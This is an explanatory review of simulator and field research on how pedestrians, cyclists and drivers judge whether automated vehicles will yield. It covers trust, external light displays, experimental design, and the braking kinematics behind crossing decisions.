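# How pedestrians, cyclists and drivers respond to automated vehicles: simulator studies of trust and yielding

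## How road users work out who goes first, and what changes without a driver

When a pedestrian wants to cross a street with no traffic light or marked crossing and a car is coming, the two have to settle who goes first. Suppose the street has two lanes and is 7 metres wide, and the car is in the far lane, 50 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h. It will reach the crossing point in 3.6 seconds. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb now, at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, will be in the far lane between 2.5 and 5 seconds from now, so the two are on course to collide unless one of them changes speed. Before stepping out, the pedestrian has to guess what the car will do. Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, split that guess into three questions: will the vehicle stop, will it stop at a safe distance, and will it stay stopped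 until the pedestrian is across?

The driver of a conventional car can look back at other road users, nod or wave, but an automated vehicle may have nobody at the wheel. Over the past decade or so, researchers have studied what difference this makes, often by putting people on virtual streets with simulated automated vehicles and recording who gives way, when people cross or drive on, and how much they trust the vehicle. Most of this research is about pedestrians, though *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, also covers studies of cyclists, drivers, e-scooter riders, people with disabilities and first responders.

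### Automated vehicles and mixed traffic

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scheme for describing automation, which has six levels. At Levels 0 to 2 a person drives, with varying amounts of help. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. In *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a Level 4 system does all the driving within limited service areas, and a Level 5 system does it on all roads and in all conditions. Strictly, the level applies to the feature in use, not the car, since one car can have features of different levels.

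For a pedestrian, an automated vehicle (AV) is one that does all the driving itself, at least within set conditions. This includes Levels 4 and 5, and Level 3 while the system is engaged. Level 3 is the awkward case because a pedestrian who looks for a driver will see someone in the driver's seat who may not be watching the road.

Mixed traffic, in which AVs share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, is already ordinary in some cities, and people there have to work out what a driverless car will do. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, runs cars that *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) places at Level 4. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service had reached 14 cities by September 2026. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that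 month, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

### Movement cues and explicit signals

Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, use the term "space-sharing conflict" for situations like the one at the kerb, where an observer can reasonably infer that two road users are heading for the same patch of road at the same time. They count it as an interaction only if both road users adapt. If the pedestrian waits and the driver passes without slowing or paying attention, only the pedestrian has adapted, so there is no interaction. One way to resolve the conflict is to yield, which means slowing or stopping so that another road user can go first.

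Road users judge each other's intentions from movement cues and explicit signals. Movement cues, which the literature calls implicit communication, come from a vehicle's speed, distance and braking. Explicit signals, such as a wave, a flash of the headlights or a honk, communicate without changing the vehicle's movement. A car that is braking has already begun to yield, whereas a driver can flash the headlights and then keep going.

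Headlight flashes and braking can both be ambiguous. Markkula and colleagues list headlight flashes among the observed ways of both yielding and claiming the right to go first. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) point out in *eHMI for All* that a car may brake because it is yielding, approaching cautiously, or because its driver or system is unsure. Misreadings like these lead to injuries. In *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020) cite an analysis of collisions involving vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. In 70% of cases, the vulnerable road user had seen the vehicle but had misunderstood the situation or made an unsuitable plan.

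Eye contact does not fit the scheme well. Under Markkula and colleagues' definitions, a look is implicit because drivers look in order to see, and others happen to learn from it. Most other researchers group eye contact with gestures because it comes from the driver rather than the vehicle's motion. That grouping is more useful for AVs, because their cameras and other sensors do not visibly turn towards what they detect, so a pedestrian cannot tell from them whether the vehicle has noticed anyone.

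### How people settle it today

If drivers and pedestrians negotiated mainly by gesture, a car without a driver would lack most of the cues people rely on. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed check of whether they do, in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*. In late 2017 they posted observers at six places without traffic lights in Leeds, Athens and Munich, mostly on roads with a 50 km/h limit. One observer watched a pedestrian who was about to cross, and another watched the approaching driver. The observers described what they saw into a voice recorder, then filled in a shared checklist of 99 possible events, which the team later merged into 20. Of the 989 observations, 701 were interactions.

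Explicit signals were rare. The observers recorded no honks and only two headlight flashes, and about 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. But 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle, and most slowed or stopped before stepping out.

The same observations show that behaviour only loosely follows right of way, the legal rule about who should go first. At the one zebra crossing in the study, where pedestrians had priority, 52 of 71 vehicles slowed for the pedestrian and 39 stopped. At the five places where drivers had priority, the share of vehicles that slowed anyway ranged from none, at a spot in Munich where people jaywalked, to 30% at the Leeds junction. Some of the drivers who did not stop at the zebra crossing may have been unsure whether the person meant to cross. Whatever the reason, a pedestrian who relied on the rule alone would often guess wrong,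 both at the zebra crossing and where drivers had priority.

Lee and colleagues also questioned 144 pedestrians just after they had crossed. In Leeds and Athens, people reported using information from the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, more than information from the driver, and about half said they had used nothing from the driver. In Munich the difference was not significant, but only 14 people answered there. Across the cities, 27% said they had used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross, considerably more than the share who gestured. The observers could not check this because they had dropped eye contact from their checklist after the pilot, when they could not be sure whether it had occurred.

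Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, also coded video of busy traffic and found that explicit communication was "rare to non-existent" and that the vehicle's motion mattered more than eye contact. Research for the UK Department for Transport, summarised in TransportXtra's *Eye contact rarely used to negotiate in shared space*, looked at streets without kerbs or formal crossings and found no instance of people negotiating by eye contact. de Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, note that darkness, sunglasses, windscreen glare and shadows regularly hide a driver's eyes.

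Speed seems to matter, though. Uttley and colleagues used a similar method in a station car park in Leeds, where vehicles generally moved below 25 km/h and no formal rule settled who went first. They observed 66 encounters between a pedestrian and a driver.

| | Lee and colleagues: mostly 50 km/h roads | Uttley and colleagues: car park |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters between a pedestrian and a driver | 701 | 66 |
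| Pedestrian made a hand gesture | about 6% | 17% |
| Driver made a hand gesture | about 4% | 12% |
| Vehicle signal | under 1% (horn or headlights) | 11% (also includes turn indicators) |

Gestures were roughly three times as common in the car park, though the sample was small and most encounters still involved none. Many of the gestures were thank-yous, made after priority was settled. The pedestrian went first in 65% of encounters and the driver in 20%; in the rest, neither had to give way. When pedestrians did not look towards the driver, 15 of 23 drivers slowed without stopping, compared with 12 of 43 when pedestrians did look. Most of the others in that second group either kept their speed or stopped completely. Drivers appear to slow as a precaution when they cannot tell whether a pedestrian has seen the car, although the sample is too small to rule out other explanations.

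There is solid evidence that road users seldom make explicit gestures that a bystander can see, at least in daylight on ordinary urban roads. The evidence is weaker for small nods and glances. Lee and colleagues had usable data on the driver's hands in only 475 of the 701 interactions, and they avoided rush hour because there was too much going on to record. More importantly, rare signals can still matter. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) draws on earlier studies to describe how pedestrians first judge speed, distance and the gap between vehicles, then look for eye contact or a wave to confirm their judgment, especially when the situation is ambiguous. On that account, pedestrians can still judge how an AV is moving, but they can't get confirmation from a driver.

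Colley and colleagues describe a German junction without signs or lights where three vehicles arrive from three sides, all turning left. The first must wait for the vehicle on its right, the second must wait for the one on its right, and the third must let the oncoming first vehicle go before it turns, so each is legally required to wait for another. Human drivers resolve this with a wave. If one of the three is an AV, it needs another way to signal that it will wait, or it has to creep forward and respond to what the others do.

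### Trust, too little and too much

Jayaraman and colleagues take their definition of trust from the automation researchers Lee and See, who describe it as an attitude that another agent will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". For a pedestrian, this means being willing to rely on the vehicle while crossing the road, when a mistake could injure them. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires or infer it from behaviour, such as how soon somebody steps out or how little they look. The two methods can give different results, because people may walk in front of a car they do not trust when they are late for a train, or wait out of politeness for one they do trust.

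Trust is well placed when it matches what the vehicle will do. A pedestrian who trusts an AV too little stays at the kerb after it has stopped, which holds up the traffic behind it. Jayaraman and colleagues cite earlier work in which pedestrians were more reluctant to cross in front of a vehicle with no driver, and incidents in which people harassed Waymo's cars because they felt unsafe around them. Markkula and colleagues warn that overly cautious AVs may also cause congestion and frustration.

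Trusting an AV too much is more dangerous than trusting it too little. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, reports a common prediction among researchers that pedestrians will feel less vulnerable around AVs and so take more risks. One specific form of too much trust is over-reliance, in which someone acts on a vehicle or its signals without checking whether its behaviour matches. De Winter and Dodou relay an example in which an AV signals that it is about to stop and a pedestrian steps out, but the AV has not detected this pedestrian and is going to stop for someone else further down the road.

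A feature that raises trust in an experiment is therefore an improvement only if people also hold back when the vehicle is not going to yield.

### A substitute for the driver's signals

One proposed replacement for the driver's cues is an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which uses lights, symbols, text or sound on the outside of the vehicle to communicate its state or intention to other road users. De Winter and Dodou trace the term to about 2016, when car makers were showing concept cars with light strips, written messages and projections onto the road. Proponents argue that driving is partly social, that drivers keep it safe with eye contact and gestures, and that automation leaves a "social interaction void" that must be filled. A literature survey had counted 70 designs by mid-2019, and others have included a smile, a spoken message and a pair of moving eyes. Colley and colleagues'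 experiment used a plainer design, a cyan band of light around the car that pulsed slowly when the car was going to yield.

Whether AVs need a display at all is in dispute, not least because drivers seldom signal today. Observing ordinary traffic cannot settle the question. Lee and colleagues, who watched human drivers, caution that AVs may look and move differently enough to change how people respond. Roadside observers also cannot vary one thing, such as how early a car brakes, while holding everything else constant.

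Researchers therefore turn to simulators, which range from an ordinary screen to a headset or a room with projected walls. A simulator can show every participant a vehicle approaching at the same speed and distance, then repeat the approach with a single change. It can also include encounters that nobody could responsibly stage with a real car, such as a vehicle signalling that it will stop and then failing to do so. Researchers can also test vehicles and displays before anyone has built them. This advantage now matters less for vehicles, because conventional cars with Level 4 capability, which Lee and colleagues described as not yet available on the roads, have since become available. It still applies to most displays. Real vehicles fitted with displays give the most realistic encounters, as Colley and colleagues say, but they cost more and involve more complicated logistics.

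The simulator's safety also makes trust harder to study. Lee and See's definition of trust requires that the person be vulnerable, but a participant on a virtual street knows that the car cannot hit them.

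## How the simulators and experiments work

Simulators differ in how they show the street and in how participants respond to it. Pedestrians walk, press a button or answer aloud. Cyclists pedal a real bicycle that stays in place, and drivers sit at a steering wheel. Schneider and Bengler (2020), in *Virtually the same?*, surveyed 87 simulator studies of pedestrians from the previous decade and attributed the growing number of such studies to virtual reality becoming more flexible and affordable.

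### Headsets, projected rooms, bicycles and driving seats

A headset simulator shows each eye a slightly different picture and redraws both as the head moves. Tran and Parker (2024), in *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, used a wireless consumer headset weighing half a kilogram, in a studio with 8 by 5 metres of clear floor. That was just enough space for participants to cross a full-scale two-lane street, 7 metres wide, on foot. In a smaller room, people have to move with a joystick or walk on the spot on a special treadmill instead of taking ordinary steps.

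The equipment is cheap, but it makes the simulation less realistic. In interviews after Tran and Parker's two studies, participants mentioned blurred objects and trouble judging the cars' speed, and a few who had no virtual body missed seeing their legs. Some crossed more casually than they would on a road because the cars could not hurt them, while others moved more cautiously because they might walk into something in the real room. Sickness was a minor problem. Of the 57 participants, 51 reported at most mild discomfort on average, and nobody had to stop.

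A CAVE simulator projects the street onto the walls and floor of a room. The one at Leeds has glass walls with projectors behind them and a walking space of 9 by 4 metres (University of Leeds, *Highly Immersive Kinematic Experimental Research (HIKER) pedestrian lab*). The picture shifts as the participant's head moves. In an experiment there, participants wore lightweight stereoscopic glasses and could see their own bodies on the virtual street (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020, *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*). The university has since installed a new floor to which researchers can fix pieces of road infrastructure (University of Leeds, *HIKER Floor Upgrade*).

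A CAVE costs far more than a headset and needs a dedicated room, according to *Simulation for All* (Azimi and Tavakoli, 2025), which gives no prices. Despite the expense, the simulated street in Kaleefathullah and colleagues' CAVE had no sound, and some participants complained about the picture quality. A CAVE also has real walls, so the experimenters put a virtual fence on the far side of the road and sounded a warning when anyone came too close.

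Bicycle simulators usually consist of a real bicycle on a trainer, an indoor exercise stand with adjustable resistance. Sensors measure wheel speed and handlebar angle, and software turns these into movement along the virtual street. In *CARLAverse*, Rebling, Nenninger and Kriesten (2026) added their own speed sensor because commercial trainers may report speed only about once a second, which is too slow to track a cyclist braking for a car. A motor on their bicycle's front fork pushes back against the rider's hands, but the frame cannot lean, so the rider steers with the handlebars alone. The simulator in *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) also records lean angle and brake pressure.

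That second rig's screen covers 100 degrees from side to side, so it doesn't show a car coming up from behind. A headset would let the cyclist look over their shoulder, but it often causes sickness on a stationary bicycle because the eyes register movement that the inner ear does not. Rebling and colleagues therefore use a monitor by default. Colley and colleagues, whose experiment put the same people in the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver, used a headset and added a fan, which made their testers feel less sick.

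Driving simulators range from a gaming wheel and pedals in front of one monitor to a full cabin on a moving platform. Commercial systems are expensive and, according to Azimi and Tavakoli, hard to adapt because their software is closed. A moving platform can only approximate the forces of driving, for instance by tilting the cabin when the driver brakes. In *TRAVERSE* (2024), researchers rated their own low-cost simulator at 9 points out of 15 on a published scale of fidelity: one for a seat that does not move, five for a 360-degree view and three for the gaming wheel and seat. The score describes only the equipment, so researchers must compare the simulator with real driving to find out whether people brake in it as they would on a road.

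The cheapest method is to show participants a video or animation on an ordinary screen, often through a web page, and ask them to indicate when they would cross. It needs no laboratory, so researchers can reach far more people. However, participants see a flat picture, cannot step into the street and usually cannot look around. The method may be good enough for testing only whether people understand a symbol or a light, but it is a poor way to find out when they would actually step off the kerb.

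### An experiment from briefing to analysis

Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested whether pedestrians come to over-rely on a light band that signals yielding, and whether it matters if the light comes on one second before or one second after the car starts to brake. Each of the 60 participants completed 50 trials on a one-lane road in about an hour and was paid £10.

Participants first read that the car was yielding whenever the light was on, and that it might or might not yield when the light was off. After five practice trials, the experiment began. Participants looked towards a corner on the right and stepped forward, which made the car appear at 30 mph (about 48 km/h). They then crossed or stayed on the pavement, walked back to the start and rated the risk, their understanding of the vehicle and their trust in it from 1 to 10.

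Two of the factors, whether and where the car braked and whether the light came on, varied within subjects, meaning that every participant experienced every version. This design compares each person with themselves, which helps because some people are bolder or faster than others. It also needs fewer participants. Colley and colleagues tested 18 combinations of road-user role, distraction and display on the same 40 people; using a separate group of 40 for each combination would have required 720 people.

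The drawback is that people learn and tire as they go. Counterbalancing gives participants different orders so that practice does not favour one version. Colley and colleagues call their study fully counterbalanced. That can be true of the three roles, which have six possible orders, but not of the 18 conditions, which have more than six quadrillion. They also checked whether answers drifted over the session and found no sign of it. A simpler solution is to shuffle the order for each participant, as Kaleefathullah and colleagues did within each block of 12 trials.

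The timing of the light varied between subjects, with one group always seeing it early and the other always seeing it late. A within-subject design would have made the comparison less clear, because someone who has learned to expect an early light cannot easily unlearn it. However, with separate groups, a difference in results may partly reflect differences between the participants themselves.

The car also drove past without slowing in four of the 12 trials in each block, so that both groups had to keep watching it. If the car stops every time, participants soon learn to walk out without looking. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2021) found that 22 of 31 headset studies mixed yielding and non-yielding vehicles, while in five the vehicle always yielded.

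Participants learn what to expect from how often the car yields and how reliably the light predicts it. In this experiment the car yielded in two thirds of trials, whereas Lee and colleagues saw at most 30% of vehicles slow down on real streets where drivers had priority. For the first 36 trials, the car always stopped when the light was on and stopped in two trials out of six when it was off. After that came a failure trial, a planned trial in which the display or vehicle does something wrong. In this one, the light came on and the car kept going. A second failure trial came at the end.

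Another way to make participants pay attention is to have them choose a gap in traffic. In *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026), researchers told 33 people in a CAVE to start crossing only after the first vehicle had passed, so they had to judge the space before the next one.

Experiments test different things depending on whether participants are told what the display means. Kaleefathullah and colleagues explained their light to participants, so they could study how people use a signal whose meaning they know. Colley and colleagues left theirs unexplained to see whether people could work it out. A display that does well in the first kind of study might do badly in the second.

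Participants also make up their own explanations for what the car does. Tran and Parker's cars followed a fixed script, but the participants did not know this. Some edged towards the road or waved to see whether the car would stop. When it drove on as scripted, several concluded that it had failed to detect them. In 30 of the 31 studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed, the vehicle did not continuously adapt to what the pedestrian did, so the two interacted less than they would on a real street. Coupled simulators can restore some of this interaction by bringing a second live person into the scene.

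Before comparing the conditions, Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded seven of the 60 participants because they had been on the road, or already across it, in more than six of the 18 trials in which the car did not yield. In some cases the car had run them over. The researchers considered this behaviour unrealistic, and they may well be right, but the study is about risky behaviour and the rule removes the people who took the most risks. They also published the results for all 60, which were generally the same. They compared each person's average with the light to that person's average without it, and then compared the early-light and late-light groups.

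### How speed, distance and braking set the difficulty

The difficulty of a crossing depends on the car's speed, its distance and the width of the lane, all of which the experimenter chooses. The car in the Leeds experiment travelled at 13.4 metres per second. When it was 40 metres from the crossing point, its time to arrival, meaning how long it would take to get there at its present speed, was 40 / 13.4 = 3.0 seconds. The lane was 4.2 metres wide, so a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second needs 4.2 / 1.4 = 3.0 seconds to cross it. Someone who steps off the kerb when the car is 40 metres away will therefore leave the lane just as the car arrives, so they need the car to slow down if it is any closer, but not if it is farther away.

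A car that brakes evenly from speed *v* to a stop over a distance *d* decelerates at a rate *a* = *v*²/2*d*. Kaleefathullah and colleagues' car braked from 13.4 m/s and stopped 3 metres short of the pedestrian. When it began braking 33 metres from the pedestrian, it had 30 metres in which to stop, which required 13.4² / (2 × 30) = 3.0 m/s². When it began at 43 metres, it had 40 metres and needed only 2.2 m/s².

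| | Braking from 33 m | Braking from 43 m |
|---|---|---|
| Time to arrival when braking starts | 2.5 s | 3.2 s |
| Time needed to cross the lane | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Braking rate | 3.0 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² |
| Time from first braking to standstill | 4.5 s | 6.0 s |
| How far the car has fallen behind a non-braking car after 1 s | 1.5 m | 1.1 m |

The distance at which the car begins to brake determines whether a pedestrian who steps out at that moment depends on it continuing to brake. At 43 metres, the pedestrian would clear the lane with 0.2 seconds to spare even if the car then stopped braking and carried on at full speed. At 33 metres, the pedestrian would be half a second too slow if the car did the same.

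Braking is also hard to see at first. After one second, a yielding car is only about a metre behind where it would be if it had not braked, and a pedestrian who waits to be sure has less time to cross. When a light comes on one second before braking, the car is still 46 or 56 metres away, and there is time to cross even if the car never slows. If people cross sooner with an early light, they may be trusting the light, or it may have drawn their attention to a gap that was already long enough.

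The speed and distance researchers choose for the approaching car affect how easy it is to cross. At a steady 30 km/h, a car 40 metres away would take 4.8 seconds to arrive, which makes for an easy crossing. Experiments with "a yielding vehicle" are therefore hard to compare without the speeds, distances and braking rates, and researchers often leave some of these out. Of the 31 studies in Tran and colleagues' review, 18 did not report the width of the street and 18 did not specify how the vehicle drove.

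Published numbers can also conflict. Tran and Parker describe a car that travelled at 50 km/h, braked at 3.5 m/s² from 50 metres away and stopped 3 metres from the participant. Steady braking at that rate would have stopped the car after 28 metres, 22 metres from the participant. Either the braking was uneven or one of the figures is wrong, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which.

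### What the measures record and what they miss

Gap acceptance is the choice to cross, or not, in the space between two vehicles. Researchers can offer gaps of different lengths to find the length at which most people will cross. But a three-second gap is 25 metres long at 30 km/h and 42 metres at 50 km/h, so people who judge by distance will seem bolder in faster traffic. The measure also doesn't distinguish between someone who walks confidently across and someone who hesitates and then runs.

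Crossing initiation time is the delay between when crossing becomes possible and when the person starts to cross. Some researchers treat crossing as possible once the vehicle begins to brake, others only once it stops. For the car that brakes from 43 metres, those moments are six seconds apart, so a pedestrian who sets off four seconds after braking begins has an initiation time of plus four seconds under the first definition and minus two under the second. Tran and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in how studies defined the time taken to cross. People who never cross have no initiation time, so an average can leave out the most cautious participants.

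Participants can use a button or controller instead of walking. In one version, they hold down a button for as long as crossing feels safe, which gives a second-by-second record of their willingness to cross as the vehicle approaches. This method works in a small room or at a desk, and it records changes of mind that a single crossing time would not show. But participants can let go of a button without consequence, while someone already in the road has to keep going or turn back. Several of Tran and Parker's participants hardly considered turning back once they had set off.

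In 23 of the 31 headset studies, participants actually crossed the virtual street. Tracking them shows their speed, their path, and any hesitation or step backwards, but not why they moved that way. A slow crossing may reflect doubt about the car or worry about the studio wall. The equivalent measures for cyclists include pedalling, braking and swerving, and those for drivers include when and how hard they brake and the gaps they choose when turning.

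Collisions are hard to interpret as a measure of danger when the car follows a script, because it will drive through a pedestrian for whom a real AV might brake. The count also depends on how a collision is defined. Kaleefathullah and colleagues counted participants who were on the road when the front of the car passed. Their car was 1.9 metres wide in a 4.2-metre lane, so if it kept to the middle, somebody could be a metre into the road without being hit. People also do not always take a virtual crash seriously, and some of Tran and Parker's participants found it funny to see another person's avatar in a collision.

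Eye tracking shows where people look, when they first look at the vehicle and for how long. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) combined eye tracking with crossing behaviour and questionnaires to study whether displays distract or mislead pedestrians on a multi-lane street. Colley and colleagues found almost no relation between how long people looked at the AV and how well they said they understood it, with a correlation of 0.03. Someone may stare at a light because it is confusing, or notice it without looking straight at it.

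The studies measure trust and perceived safety with questionnaires, but the wording varies. Kaleefathullah and colleagues used one statement, "I trust the behavior and appearance of the automated vehicle", so someone who trusts the driving but not the light has no good answer. Colley and colleagues used two statements about trusting and relying on "the system", which could mean the car, the display or both. For perceived safety, they asked people to rate themselves on scales between pairs of words such as "anxious" and "relaxed". Tran and colleagues found no agreed instrument for trust, so scores often cannot be compared across studies.

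*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* points out that over-reliance is a behaviour. Even a good trust scale therefore cannot detect it. Detecting it requires trials in which following the display would be a mistake.

### What reviews of the method found

Tran and colleagues' review is the most complete account of how researchers have used headsets. In 29 of the 31 studies, the participant encountered one vehicle at a time, with no other pedestrians involved. About half the studies included several vehicles, but the others had usually passed before the encounter being studied. Traffic came from one direction in 27 studies, and nearly all the studies were set in daylight and ordinary weather. Only three reports mentioned engine noise, although pedestrians on a real street may hear a car before they see it.

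Starting with one person and one car makes sense because any change in behaviour must then come from that car. But a display that works there may be less clear when four vehicles light up at once, or when two pedestrians both think the signal is for them. The review covers work up to November 2020, and some researchers have since studied busier streets. Tran and Parker included traffic in both directions and, in a second study, had two people share the street. Colley and colleagues added human-driven cars, bystanders and cyclists who cut across the participant's path.

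Colley, Walch and Rukzio (2019) reviewed seven virtual-reality studies in *For a Better (Simulated) World* and noted that all were set in Western cities. Habits and expectations about crossing differ between countries, so the results may not apply elsewhere. The studies also did not use a standard set of questionnaires. Two years later, Tran and colleagues found the same lack of standards in the 31 studies they reviewed, of which 24 measured crossing behaviour, 12 perceived safety and only eight trust.

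Recent experiments also rely heavily on young adults, many of them students, though Tran and colleagues did not count participants' ages. One of the smallest, *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), had 18 participants, including 16 women.

| Study | Participants | Ages | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleefathullah and colleagues | 60 | 18–35 | all students or university employees |
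| Colley and colleagues | 40 | 21–30 | 30 students |
| *Are eHMIs always helpful?* | 45 | 20–28 | 31 men |
| *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* | 18 | 18–34 | 16 women |
| Tran and Parker, two studies | 57 | 51 under 35 | excluded people whose mobility impairments could affect walking |

Age affects which gaps pedestrians can use, even if older people trust AVs as much as students do. An older pedestrian who walks at 1 metre per second needs 4.2 seconds to cross the lane in the Leeds experiment. The car that began braking at 43 metres was only 3.2 seconds away, so a student could just about use the gap, but it would be a second too short for the older pedestrian.

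## Pedestrians and the way the vehicle drives

Researchers have varied an automated vehicle's speed, braking and driving style, as well as the type of crossing, to find out what makes pedestrians step off the kerb.

### Early and late braking

In *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023) put 30 people aged 20 to 67 in the Leeds CAVE, on a one-lane road with no marked crossing. A driverless car approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h and was 3 or 6 seconds away when the trial began. It braked at once, braked late or kept its speed. At 40 km/h, for example, a car 6 seconds away started 67 metres from the pedestrian. If it braked at once, it slowed at 1.0 m/s². If it braked late, it held its speed for 3.4 seconds and then braked harder, at 2.3 m/s².

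Each participant had 36 chances to cross. They then watched clips of the car's approaches, cut off at four distances, and answered whether the car was stopping for them or passing. This let the researchers compare participants' beliefs about the car with their behavior in front of it.

Participants crossed earlier when the car braked early, and they were better at recognising that it was yielding. But they tended to assume a slow car was yielding even when it was holding its speed. An AV that drives slowly because a street is busy may therefore lead people to step into the road when it isn't yielding.

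When the car was far away, people thought a faster car was less likely to be yielding, yet they were more willing to cross in front of it. This is probably because a faster car is farther away for the same time to arrival. People who think they have plenty of room do not need to work out whether the car will yield.

### Why slight braking is hard to see

Pedestrians judge an approaching car partly by how fast its image grows. A car of width *w* at distance *D* takes up an angle of about *w*/*D* in their view. At speed *v*, that angle grows at a rate of about *wv*/*D*², which researchers call looming. In a doctoral thesis, Tian (2023) found that people were less likely to accept a gap when looming was stronger.

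Looming is a poor guide to how soon a car will arrive. If a car is *T* seconds away, then *D* = *vT*, and the rate of growth becomes *w*/(*vT*²). If two cars will arrive at the same moment, the faster one looms less. For the same arrival time, looming at 55 km/h is less than half what it is at 25 km/h, so a faster car can seem safer than it is.

Gentle braking is also hard to detect from looming. If the car that starts to brake 67 metres away is 1.9 metres wide, its image after one second is less than 1% smaller than it would have been without braking. The image is also growing faster than when braking began, because the car is closer. If the car is seen head-on, brakes evenly and stops 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, its image grows faster and faster until the car is about 3.5 metres away.

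The rate at which a car's time to arrival falls is a better cue, but it is harder to pick up. The time to arrival is *D*/*v*, which equals the angle divided by its rate of growth. For a car at steady speed, it falls by one second every second. For a car braking at rate *a*, it changes at a rate of −1 + *aD*/*v*². Stopping within distance *D* takes *a* = *v*²/(2*D*), which makes the rate −0.5. A pedestrian can in principle tell that a car will stop in time if its time to arrival is falling by less than half a second every second. At 67 metres, they would have to judge this from an image 1.6 degrees wide.

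### Crossing early or waiting for the car to stop

When a car yields, the times when pedestrians step out tend to form two peaks. The first peak comes while the car is still far enough away that people can cross without it yielding. As the car gets closer, few people set off because the gap is too short to cross and the braking is not yet obvious. The second peak comes when the car has almost stopped.

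In *Crossing in the dark* (2026), Lee, Madigan and colleagues compared how 29 younger adults and 17 people aged 64 to 77 decided whether to cross between two cars in the Leeds CAVE simulator. The cars were 3 or 5 seconds apart, and in half the trials the second car began to brake 30 metres away. At 25 mph (40 km/h) with a 5-second gap, the second car was still 56 metres away when the first one passed. It would not start braking for more than two seconds, so anyone who set off in that time was relying on the gap alone.

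When the second car did not brake, older people who crossed started sooner than younger ones, which made up for their slower walking. When they instead waited for clear braking, they waited longer. At night, both groups felt less safe and were less likely to cross.

An average can hide a split between pedestrians who leave early and those who wait. If half the participants leave after one second and half after seven, the average is four, although nobody left then. A change that leads a few people to leave early may therefore look as if it made everyone slightly faster. When pedestrians leave also matters for traffic. Tran and colleagues note that an AV that yields early and gently may be able to speed up again without stopping, but only if the pedestrian leaves early.

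Lee, Rhee and colleagues (2020), in *Gentlemen on the Road*, looked for signs of uncertainty in how people turned their heads. Their 37 participants (the abstract gives 39) wore a headset and crossed one-lane roads in front of small, medium and large AVs that yielded quickly, slowly or not at all. A machine-learning method sorted 248 recordings into six patterns, stretching the recordings in time to match people who made the same movements at different paces. In two patterns, people faced roughly straight ahead throughout. In the other four, they turned towards or away from the car at different stages.

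The researchers concluded that slow yielding was more confusing. The interviews support this, since participants said they needed longer to decide whether a slowly stopping car was yielding. The head movements are harder to interpret. Three experts judged which head directions showed trust, but someone facing forward may be watching the car out of the corner of their eye. The researchers also suggest that some participants avoided looking at the car, hoping it would yield.

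This is compatible with the advantage of early braking. The cars in this experiment never went above 19 km/h and reacted to a pedestrian only within 7 metres. A car that yielded slowly was still rolling when it was almost at the crossing, whereas Tian and colleagues' early-braking cars started to slow at least 20 metres away.

### How a zebra crossing changes the meaning of braking

Cars also brake for reasons that have nothing to do with pedestrians. In *Pedestrian interactions with Automated Vehicles*, Madigan, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied this in the CAVE at a crossroads of two one-way streets. Each of 38 people completed 52 trials, half of them with a zebra crossing. A car came from the right or from the road opposite and always stopped at the junction line first. On yielding trials, it then crept forward for four seconds and stopped again about 4 metres from the pedestrian. On non-yielding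 trials, it pulled away from the line and drove across the pedestrian's path. The first few seconds therefore looked the same on both types of trial.

The published braking rate for the junction stop is 8.33 m/s², which would make it an emergency stop. The units appear to be wrong, because slowing from 25 mph to a standstill in three seconds is 8.33 miles per hour per second, or 3.7 m/s².

Participants crossed before the car in 77% of trials when it yielded and 26% when it did not. The zebra crossing made them set off earlier in both cases.

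| | With zebra | Without zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before setting off, car yielded | 6.1 s | 8.9 s |
| Average time before setting off, car did not yield | 5.2 s | 6.8 s |
| Share of crossings that began as the car braked for the junction, car did not yield | 33% | 11% |

The difference of almost three seconds on yielding trials fits the two peaks. More people crossed while the car was braking or creeping forward when there was a zebra crossing, while more waited until it had stopped or gone past when there wasn't one.

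The people in the bottom row stepped out in front of a car that was not going to yield. The car stopped 8 to 9 metres away and then accelerated at only 0.89 m/s², so it needed more than four seconds to reach them. Crossing the 3.6-metre lane takes about 2.6 seconds at an ordinary walking pace. Many of these people had time to cross whatever the car did next, so the 26% should not be read as a count of mistakes.

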